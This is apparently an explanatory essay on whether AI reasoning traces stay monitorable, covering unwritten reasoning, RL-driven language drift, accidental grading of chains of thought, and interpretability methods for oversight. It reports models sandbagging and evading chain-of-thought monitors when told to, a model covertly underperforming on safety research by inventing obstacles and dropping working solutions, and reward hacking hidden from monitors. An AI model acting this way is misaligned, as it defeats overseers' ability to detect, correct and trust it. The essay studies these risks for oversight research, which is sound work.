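- Researchers told it to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught under 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's.
- In a test where OpenAI ordered an attack on a decoy system, simply mentioning the monitor made Astra write much less. Some successful attacks involved no chain of thought at all, although a monitor that also saw the actions caught every one.
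- In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own code, Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the chain of thought. It almost never got past a specialized monitor with the full record.

OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that a model can carry out without a chain of thought. This may understate the risk, given Korbak and colleagues' point that a model could leave only the incriminating part of its reasoning unwritten. An agent could work out in plain English how a company's backup system operates, then decide to disable it without writing that decision down. With a longer no-CoT horizon, the unwritten part could involve more reasoning.

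Most of these tests involved telling Astra to misbehave or to hide, and OpenAI says that without such instructions Astra respects security limits more often than Sol does. But at least one problem appeared without them. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that Astra added needless steps, dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist when it did safety research. In a matched programming test, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when OpenAI presented the task as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

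Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that Astra did this strategically. He thought it more likely that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. Either way, researchers noticed the problem because the work was poor, not because the written reasoning revealed it.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

In September 2026, Amir Efrati of The Information, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development, reported that the model uses recurrent depth. He wrote that the technique improved Astra's answers but meant that less of such models' thinking would be visible. He added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

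Some safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, who had relied on chains of thought in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. The report suggested to him that Astra's loops were limited, so he worried mainly about future models, which might eventually do nearly all their reasoning in activations if developers kept adding rounds. His colleague Buck Shlegeris pointed out that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

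Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has. If it had 100, Astra would run at most 200 between one token and the next, a little more than in the example with one extra round. The reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, welcomed how small the increase was but still urged companies to go no further. Another researcher, who posts as xuan, had expected a small increase and said that about a hundred passes' worth of computation before each token would be much more worrying.

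Pachocki's figure rules out the most alarming possibilities for unwritten reasoning. It is less helpful for explaining Astra's results, because it uses GPT-4, a 2023 model, as the baseline, while the decline in monitorability is relative to Sol, a 2026 model. Depth might have doubled between Sol and Astra or barely changed.

OpenAI's statements about the cause also differ in scope. In the system card, the company says it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in controllability. It makes no such statement there about no-CoT capability, which extra rounds would be expected to improve. Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, went further. According to Gizmodo, he said the drop in monitorability came from the models becoming more intelligent, not from changes in architecture.

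The speed of the change is some reason to doubt that explanation. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, predicted that no-CoT horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. Astra seems to have got there in September 2026. A jump that far above the trend might come from looping, new training data or contaminated tests, or, as Korbak believes, from an unusually large gain in general ability. OpenAI could run experiments to separate these causes, but outsiders can't.

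### Better prediction, less need to write

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), published two months after the release, is OpenAI's fullest explanation so far. Pachocki was one of the study's advisers. It examined how initial training, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and controllability. According to Inc. Russia, it covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to Astra.

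Wang and colleagues found that no-CoT reasoning improves as the *perplexity* of the base model falls. The base model is the network after its initial training on text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts that text. If the model gave the N tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

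Better prediction plausibly brings more unwritten reasoning. Suppose a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408" with no working. A model that only recognizes the format will spread its probability over many three-digit numbers. To give 408 a high probability, it must either have memorized the answer or do the multiplication before it reaches that token. Human text is full of conclusions whose reasoning the writer left out, and initial training rewards a model for reaching them in one pass.

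This finding is more troubling for oversight than the news about looping. A developer can choose not to repeat layers, but lower perplexity is the basic goal of initial training, so every company that builds a stronger base model pursues it. Wang and colleagues also found that some architecture changes improve no-CoT reasoning. That doesn't contradict the system card, which ruled out architecture only as a cause of controllability, but it does make Korbak's broader explanation harder to accept in full, unless Astra's own loops had very little effect.

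Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by earlier models can both increase controllability. The reinforcement learning result reverses the one from March. The March experiments used problems with checkable answers, while current models also train on long tasks with tools and other agents. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that the ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He has named three causes: models increasingly mix their reasoning with communication that developers do supervise, they are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better initial training makes them smarter even when they don't reason in words. The first cause might explain the reversal, since training on supervised messages could also shape the private text around them.

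How well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one are indirect measures of monitorability, and Wang and colleagues call them imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that, in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. A model may be able to avoid a forbidden word without being able to mislead a reader about its plans. Wang and colleagues still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. That forecast is consistent with OpenAI's statement, quoted in thezvi's newsletter *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

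### What would settle the question

Models can do some hard reasoning without writing it down. Coconut showed this in a toy setting, and Astra appears to do in one pass some mathematics that takes a skilled person many minutes. The dispute is about how much reasoning can happen this way, and whether it depends on design choices that developers could reverse.

The best way to identify the cause would be for OpenAI to train two versions of a model on the same data with the same computing power, one that repeats some layers and one that doesn't, and measure how much reasoning each can do without writing it down. If the versions were about equal, the rise in unwritten reasoning would come mainly from better prediction, and a ban on looping would do little to preserve monitoring. If the looped version did far better, a ban could delay further increases. Publishing the opaque serial depth of Sol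 and Astra would be an easier first step.

Outsiders can more easily study how much a model can reason without writing it down. Researchers need new, unpublished problems, so that a model can't have seen the answers. The problems should take people from one hour to several days, so that the estimate no longer depends on imaginary tasks. Researchers also need to test planning and sabotage, not only mathematics. The UK institute did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it makes no claim about whether Astra can evade monitors in practice.

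The most direct warning would come from repeating OpenAI's secret mathematics test on each new model, with the same problems and a monitor that doesn't know what to look for. Astra needed at least 1,000 tokens for those problems and could not solve them unnoticed. If a later model solves them while writing only about the programming job, overseers can no longer assume that a model will write down a plan of that difficulty.

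## Whether learning from reward moves reasoning away from human language

A model that has to write out its reasoning could still write it in a form people can't follow. Silver and Sutton expect self-learning agents to find better media for thought than human language. Whether that happens in written reasoning depends on how reinforcement learning changes the text during training. So far, language models trained this way have reasoned mostly in human language, with some strange wording. Overseers have had more trouble with reasoning that is in fluent English but leaves out information they need.

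### What a reward for correct answers leaves open

Reinforcement learning often works by comparison. In a method called *group relative policy optimization*, the model answers the same question several times, and the training procedure gives each response an *advantage*:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in a response with a negative one. A calculation, a polite phrase and a Chinese word in the same response all get the same advantage.

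Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, with eight responses entirely in English and eight that mix English with Chinese. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four responses of each kind are correct, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages for each kind add up to zero, and training doesn't favour either way of writing. But if five of the mixed responses and three of the English ones are correct, the totals are +2 and −2, and the model will mix languages slightly more often, even if the mixed responses did better by luck.

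Such a reward gives the model no reason to keep writing English and no general reason to stop. A new way of writing can spread only if the model tries it and happens to get good results. Because the model starts with habits it learned from human text, it will rarely try anything else, which is an obstacle to Silver and Sutton's prediction.

Many developers also penalize the model when its word choices differ too much from those of a reference copy. This penalty can keep the text close to human language if the reference copy never changes, but it only slows the drift if the developer keeps replacing that copy with newer versions of the model.

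### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early test of reinforcement learning without human reasoning examples. Developers usually show a model worked solutions before this stage, but DeepSeek skipped them because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned reward for correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic, and for putting its reasoning between two markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

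During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. The reasoning also grew much longer, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000 of 10,400. The model had learned to stop and check its work, and it used an ordinary English word to do so.

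DeepSeek-R1-Zero also began to mix English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, and DeepSeek found its reasoning hard to read. The penalty for straying from the reference copy had a small weight, and DeepSeek replaced the copy every 400 steps, so training did little to preserve the original model's writing habits. Even so, the model was mixing two languages it already knew. A bilingual person could follow the mixture, and so could most language models used as monitors. This supports the idea that reward alone won't keep a model's text stable, but it is weak evidence that reward leads a model to reason in something other than human language.

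For its next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

A chain of 1,000 words with 950 in English would score 0.95. To find out whether the extra reward hurt performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model of 7 billion parameters with and without it. The language stayed stable with the reward but became steadily less consistent without it. The model trained with the reward did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming.

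If mixing languages had been a much better way to think, preventing it should have reduced performance more. But DeepSeek ran the test on a small model and did not repeat it on R1-Zero, so the drop could be larger for a stronger model after longer training. The formula also only counts words, so English nonsense would get full marks, as would a clear but false explanation in English.

English words can lose their usual meaning too. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* discusses reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 wrote about "synergy customizing illusions" while deciding to lie about scientific data. This looks like an early form of what Schulz calls linguistic drift, though a reader could still recognize the decision to lie.

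### Shorter reasoning and better-looking answers

A length penalty rewards a model for moving away from ordinary prose, which a reward for correct answers alone does not. Every token uses the developer's computing time, so the developer might subtract 0.0001 from the reward for each one. If a correct answer earns 1, then 2,000 tokens of explanation lower the reward by 0.2. The model can get a higher reward by leaving out anything that doesn't help it reach the answer, including sentences that would have helped a reader. Replacing a phrase with a shorter private abbreviation also raises the reward, if the abbreviation works as well.

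A length limit can have a similar effect. DeepSeek limited R1-Zero to 32,768 tokens per response until training step 8,200, then doubled the limit. The length and accuracy of its responses both jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been restricting its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* does not report whether the limit also compressed the wording.

Training answers to look good may also spill over into the reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues warned. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt, judging from outside Anthropic, guesses that this spillover is the main reason its models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the space for the answer, and sometimes reason in the answer, where graders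 see it.

A model can also inherit these habits from earlier models. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it trained the model early on with transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The effects of grading reasoning could therefore last for several generations of models after a developer stops doing it.

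DeepSeek deliberately based R1's harmlessness reward on its reasoning as well as its final summary. The helpfulness reward considered only the summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. Grading the reasoning could make the model safer, but it could also teach the model not to write down harmful ideas that still influence what it does.

### Reasoning graded by mistake

Some developers have accidentally graded chains of thought. Anthropic reports that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved tasks on computer screens, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

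According to Redwood Research, this was at least the second independent incident at the company. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

Redwood suggests that checking 100 random inputs to the reward system could have caught the larger error. If 8% contained a chain of thought, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. A developer can search for such errors on a larger scale by changing only the reasoning in many transcripts and seeing whether the reward changes.

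In its post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to look for it and found that some of its graders had seen chains of thought. Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI described the problem in May 2026, after sharing a draft with Redwood. They concluded that the damage was probably small, because access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the error and got the same monitorability result.

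Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. It points out that an important effect could still be too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the training runs. If the model admitted to a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those runs and got a lower reward each time, this would affect only 15 in a million of all runs (0.015 × 0.001). The model might learn to stop admitting the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the general monitorability score would not fall.

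OpenAI also graded reasoning on purpose in experiments, nearly all of which had more affected samples than any released model. This much grading did not change the features OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood replied that other features, such as rare admissions of bad intentions, might change much faster. It estimates a roughly 3% chance that the error suppressed such admissions.

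Both companies' reports concern what models reveal, and neither company found that its models had stopped using human language. Anthropic tested this more directly by replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase. The model did just as well on mathematics problems, so it apparently wasn't relying on meaning hidden in the exact words. The test covered only mathematics, and a paraphrase can't reveal a motive that the model never wrote down.

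### Wrong rewards and ordinary English

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied training in which the reward for the answer is wrong and nobody grades the reasoning. They trained each of three open models twice on the same prompts, rewarding one copy for doing what the prompt asked and the other for doing something else. Because the prompts were identical, a monitor couldn't identify the second copy by looking for a planted hint.

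| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the wrong reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A response within a word limit | A response over the limit |
| Judging | Scores for two answers that people liked equally | A high score for the answer from Google's Gemini |
| Programming | A correct solution | A solution that passed some tests but not all |

In the judging task, the two scores had to add up to 1. The wrong reward gave a model the full 1 point for scoring Gemini's answer 0.9 and the other answer 0.1. The correct reward was highest when both answers scored 0.5, and would have given the same response 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6.

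By the end of training, the copies with the wrong reward exploited it in 87% of their responses on average, while the other copies produced the same kinds of response 5% of the time. A recent OpenAI model that read the reasoning flagged 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. Monitorability averaged 0.13 out of 1 on the g-mean² measure, and none of the nine combinations of task and model scored above 0.31.

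In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times too much. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. Some of the programming models shortened their reasoning to phrases such as "Output code", although the reward did not penalize length. A more capable monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful information, such as a draft of the faulty program.

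Average monitorability remained about as low when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so the contradiction between prompt and reward was not the whole explanation. They also gave the models' reasoning to copies that had never learned to exceed the limit. Reasoning that only listed many topics led those copies to write too much about as often as reasoning that stated the aim outright. The written reasoning could therefore affect the result even when a monitor could not tell from it why the result would be wrong.

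The reasoning of the cheating models that Baker and colleagues studied revealed much more of the misbehaviour, possibly because those models had to work out how to get around the tests, whereas writing too much or favouring Gemini takes little thought. This fits the view that reasoning reveals misbehaviour mainly when the misbehaviour requires it. Yan and Hewitt's rewards were also simpler and more consistently wrong than most mistakes in real training would be, so the 18% figure is a poor estimate for commercial models. Yan and Hewitt found that adding a description of the reward during training made the reasoning much more revealing.

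These results count against treating readable English as a sign that oversight works. The writing models' reasoning would have passed a test of grammar or language consistency but misled a reader who trusted it.

### When training reduced control

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's reasoning less useful to overseers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that monitorability often improves early in training along with general performance, then frequently levels off or falls.

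OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes the March 2026 tests in which models rarely followed instructions about their reasoning. The test suite, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks built from ordinary problems. Success rates for frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, and larger models had somewhat more control.

The more than tenfold drop in control during reinforcement learning occurred in OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model with 7 billion parameters that was learning mathematics. The model probably lost this control because the reward never depended on following instructions in the reasoning. Rewarding only the answer might therefore leave nothing that directly keeps the reasoning in ordinary English, but it might also give the model no practice in managing what a monitor sees.

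Telling models that someone was monitoring them only slightly increased their control over their reasoning. An automatic search found prompts that increased control on some instructions, but these prompts helped little with new kinds of instructions. On this evidence, OpenAI considered deliberate control of reasoning unlikely to be a major risk at the time. But low control doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, since a model that writes gibberish may also fail to avoid a word it was told not to use.

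In Astra, by contrast, control rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's November study found can happen. The March result came from a small model learning only mathematics, so neither result shows what reinforcement learning does in general.

### Agents that talk while they work

Pachocki explains part of the change by describing a boundary that OpenAI has tried to preserve since its first reasoning models. OpenAI rewards the results of reasoning but tries not to grade the reasoning itself. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to protect this boundary.

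The boundary between reasoning and output was fairly clear when a model reasoned once and then gave one answer. Newer agents keep switching between reasoning, using tools, and talking to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of the messages and tool calls because they can mislead a customer or delete a file. A programming agent may write in its private reasoning that it will skip a failing test, then tell a colleague so in almost the same words. If a grader penalizes the message, the agent may learn to describe the decision more favourably in both the message and its reasoning.

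Pachocki also names models' improving ability to reason about their own reasoning as a cause, but this describes what happened more than why it happened. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, makes a similar criticism and lists possible causes that the essay omits. Training data now contains much discussion of chain-of-thought monitoring, so a model may know more about how monitors work. Developers have also changed training environments, and Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth. The essay does not include an experiment that separates these causes from supervised conversation.

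Astra does not seem to have moved away from human language, and OpenAI saw no evidence that it hid reasoning inside ordinary text. An agent under the pressure Pachocki describes would have a reason to keep writing good English, because the people and graders who read its messages expect it.

### Agents with a long stream of experience

Pachocki's explanation could apply even more strongly to the agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind. If a reasoning model writes 9,000 tokens privately and then a 1,000-token answer, graders see a tenth of its text. A health assistant might send its user 50 messages of 100 tokens in a day and write only 5,000 tokens privately, so half its text would be open to feedback. The share would be higher still if it kept notes that its user could read and correct.

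Because the assistant would keep learning after its release, the user's reactions could also keep shaping how it writes. Small daily changes might go unnoticed until someone compared this month's reasoning with last year's.

The pressure on an agent to make its text look good depends, however, on where its reward comes from. An agent that designs materials and earns reward from their measured strength would face less of this pressure than a chatbot whose graders read every answer, because the measurement doesn't depend on how the agent explains its design. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards could therefore weaken the effect that Pachocki describes. But they would not keep the agent's private text readable, and they could still be wrong in the way Yan and Hewitt studied. The health assistant's reward would combine measurements with human judgment, since Silver and Sutton want the user's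 feedback to adjust how much each measurement counts.

All the language models discussed here, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, first learned from human text. The "Zero" means that it had no human reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, but its base model had already learned English and Chinese. AlphaZero learned without human games or language. Results from R1-Zero can therefore help predict how far a language model will drift from human language, but they can't show whether an agent trained without human data would ever come to use it.

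Such an agent, like the system that Ineffable Intelligence's investors describe, would not start out reasoning in English, so Silver and Sutton's prediction is most plausible for agents of this kind. For agents that start as language models, current evidence supports the weaker prediction that their wording will drift and become less informative under some kinds of training.

### An experiment on drift

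A developer could test this by training several copies of one language model on the same long tasks. By the end, each copy would have had about a hundred times more reinforcement learning than at the first measurement. One copy would earn reward only for measured results. Another would also be graded on its messages to people and other agents, and a third would have a length penalty instead of those graders. None would be graded on its private reasoning, which the developer would check by changing the reasoning and confirming that the reward stayed the same. Any penalty for straying from a reference copy would have to be the same in every run.

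At regular points, the researchers would replace each model's private reasoning with a plain-English paraphrase and let the model continue. If accuracy fell from 80% to 79%, the paraphrase would have kept almost everything the model needed. If it fell from 80% to 50% late in training, the paraphrase would have lost something the model relied on. If this loss grew steadily in the copy rewarded only for results, that would strongly support Silver and Sutton's prediction. Researchers would still have to check whether people could learn the new way of writing, since a paraphrase may fail to capture an unfamiliar idea that an expert could learn to understand.

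The same runs could test Pachocki's explanation if researchers also measured how well each copy could control its reasoning. He would be right about the cause if control rose mainly in the copy whose messages had graders. If it rose equally in all three, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as greater general ability or the long tasks. To test whether the reasoning still revealed misbehaviour, the researchers could include a few rewards they knew were wrong, as Yan and Hewitt did, and measure how often a monitor detected it.

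## What oversight remains without a readable trace

Overseers who can't read an agent's reasoning can still watch what it does and examine its activations. Researchers can now turn a language model's activations into rough English. In agents that never learned a language, they have found individual concepts and plans, but so far only in agents that play games, and each one took a lot of work to find.

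### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero trained without human games, so it may have learned things about chess that people don't know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach it to four grandmasters.

They started from AlphaZero's own choices. When AlphaZero searches a position, it prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues recorded the activations along both kinds of line and looked for a list of weights v such that

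v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A list of weights that passes this test picks out something the preferred lines have more of, without anyone having to name it beforehand.

Many such patterns would not be useful to a person. The researchers therefore tried teaching each one to a weaker version of AlphaZero, using example positions, and dropped it if the weaker version didn't improve on other positions of the same kind. They also dropped patterns that fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's. They turned each remaining pattern into a set of puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

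The grandmasters first tried some puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, an average of about 22. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary. In a set of 16 puzzles, one more correct answer adds 6.25 points, so the smallest gain could be luck. All four players studied the solutions, so it is hard to know how much they would have improved through practice alone.

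The study is still the best evidence that people can learn ideas from a system that never used human language. But all four players were current or former world champions, and few organizations could find overseers that skilled in every subject an agent works on. The concepts also concern what makes a chess move good. Someone overseeing the health assistant would want to know its goal, and understanding its methods better might not reveal that.

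Human concepts may be harder to find in the parts of a network that contribute most to its strength. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward alien representations. Accuracy could also fall because those layers discard facts about the position once the network has used them to choose a move.

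### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban agent

AlphaZero has a built-in search that researchers can record, but other agents may plan without one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found such planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in world model and had learned from 250 million moves.

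For each square of the grid, each of the agent's three layers holds 32 numbers. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers might encode two facts about the future: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. To check, they trained *linear probes*, which are simple formulas that calculate a score for each possible answer k:

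score_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. It has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it is far too simple to solve the puzzle itself. The correct answers for training came from recordings of what the agent went on to do in 3,000 games. Probes that used the agent's activations did far better than similar probes that used only the board, so the agent must have worked out much of the information itself.

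When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes step by step, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait for five moves before acting.

Bush and colleagues then checked whether the agent acted on these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations by adding the probe's own weights:

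g′ = g + w_k

The researchers added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% when they added random numbers of similar size. For choices about where to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The method worked less well for boxes in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

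So researchers can read a plan in an agent that has no language, and change its behavior by changing the plan. But they had to guess the right concepts in advance, which the rules of Sokoban make fairly easy, and they needed recordings of thousands of finished games to learn what each pattern of activations meant. Nobody would have such recordings for a harmful plan that an agent had never carried out. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

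### Probes for language models

*Activation monitoring* uses the same idea on a language model. A developer collects activations from cases where the model has some property, such as recognizing that it is in a test, and from cases where it doesn't. Training then finds weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is high for the first group and low for the second, where h is the list of numbers at one position in the text. During use, an alarm goes off whenever the score passes a threshold.

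If h has 8,192 numbers, each check takes about 8,192 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the billions in a forward pass. A developer can therefore check every token, including those in an answer given without a chain of thought. But a probe can detect only the property that its examples represent. If all the examples of deception came from role-playing games, the probe might detect role-play rather than deception.

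With a *sparse autoencoder*, researchers don't have to choose properties in advance. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Someone then has to work out what each pattern means, usually by looking at the texts in which it is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this labelling as the slowest step, and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

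### Turning activations into English

A newer method produces the description directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models made from copies of the one being studied. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second is trained to reproduce the activation from that description alone. The first is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reproduction is to the original.

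The measure of success is

1 − (average squared error / average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means the description is no help, and 1 means perfect reproduction. The Anthropic team's systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. This measure doesn't require readable English, and without preparation the first model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They found little sign that the descriptions carried hidden codes, because paraphrasing them or translating them into French made reproduction only slightly worse.

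Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to check, among other things, whether the model recognized tests without mentioning this in its text. For each response, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the response if any description referred to a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which turned out to be about designing tests. It happened in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. The share of counted responses also fell when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, as it should if the method measures recognition of tests.

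In a harder trial, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its makers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in a reward system. The training data included an invented study describing 52 such errors, and the model learned to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. With the new method, the agent could find the underlying cause without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. But it didn't find many more of the individual behaviours. When the agent could search only the initial training data, it found the invented study almost at once, and the new method added nothing.

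These descriptions often include false details about the text the model is reading, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in it. Anthropic's researchers therefore trust general themes more than details, and put more weight on claims that recur across several tokens. They can check a claim about the text against the text, but they have no similar check for a claim about what the model believes. The model that writes the descriptions might also add inferences that were never in the activation.

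The results also depend on which tokens and which layer are read. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, its written text mentioned its suspicions more often than the descriptions did. If 2% of a response's tokens carried a sign of suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them about 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Sampling explains only part of the gap, because descriptions from positions right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. In the trial with Haiku 3.5, a system that read activations just before the middle of the network revealed that the model knew about the reward errors, but one that read them two-thirds of the way through did not.

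The method also takes too much computation to apply to every token of a long transcript. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that about the practical limit, and many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Investigators would have to choose which passages to examine, whereas a probe could cover all of them.

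Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since improved the method in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing also worked on the original paper. The new version uses several layers and positions together, works better on long transcripts, and produces fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether it could reveal knowledge the model hadn't stated, show that a hint had misled the model, and detect when the model made something up without saying so. Every result improved early in training, but some got worse with further training. Developers therefore can't assume that the version that best reproduces activations is also best for oversight.

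### The words a model is ready to say

Another method from Anthropic looks for concepts that a model could easily put into words, whether or not it ever does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the last layer, at the same position and later ones. The measurement for layer ℓ is a table of numbers

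J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the one at the top. They average over a thousand varied texts, so that J_ℓ captures what the model tends to do with an activation in general and not only what it does in one passage. Multiplying a new activation by J_ℓ, then applying the model's usual final step for choosing a token, gives a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. The top few are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

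These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. The method can show that a model has detected a bug in code or possible planted instructions in a search result. For a model trained to write malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, they included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had not shown before. A developer could use this to find out whether a model's good behaviour in a test depends on recognizing the test.

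Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small part of the model's activity represents concepts the model could put into words. When they suppressed this part, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This resembles Korbak and colleagues' argument that some plans are too long for a model to complete without writing. If complex unwritten reasoning also has to pass through these concepts, overseers could look for it there even when the chain of thought is empty. The comparison is limited, because most of what the network represents lies outside this part.

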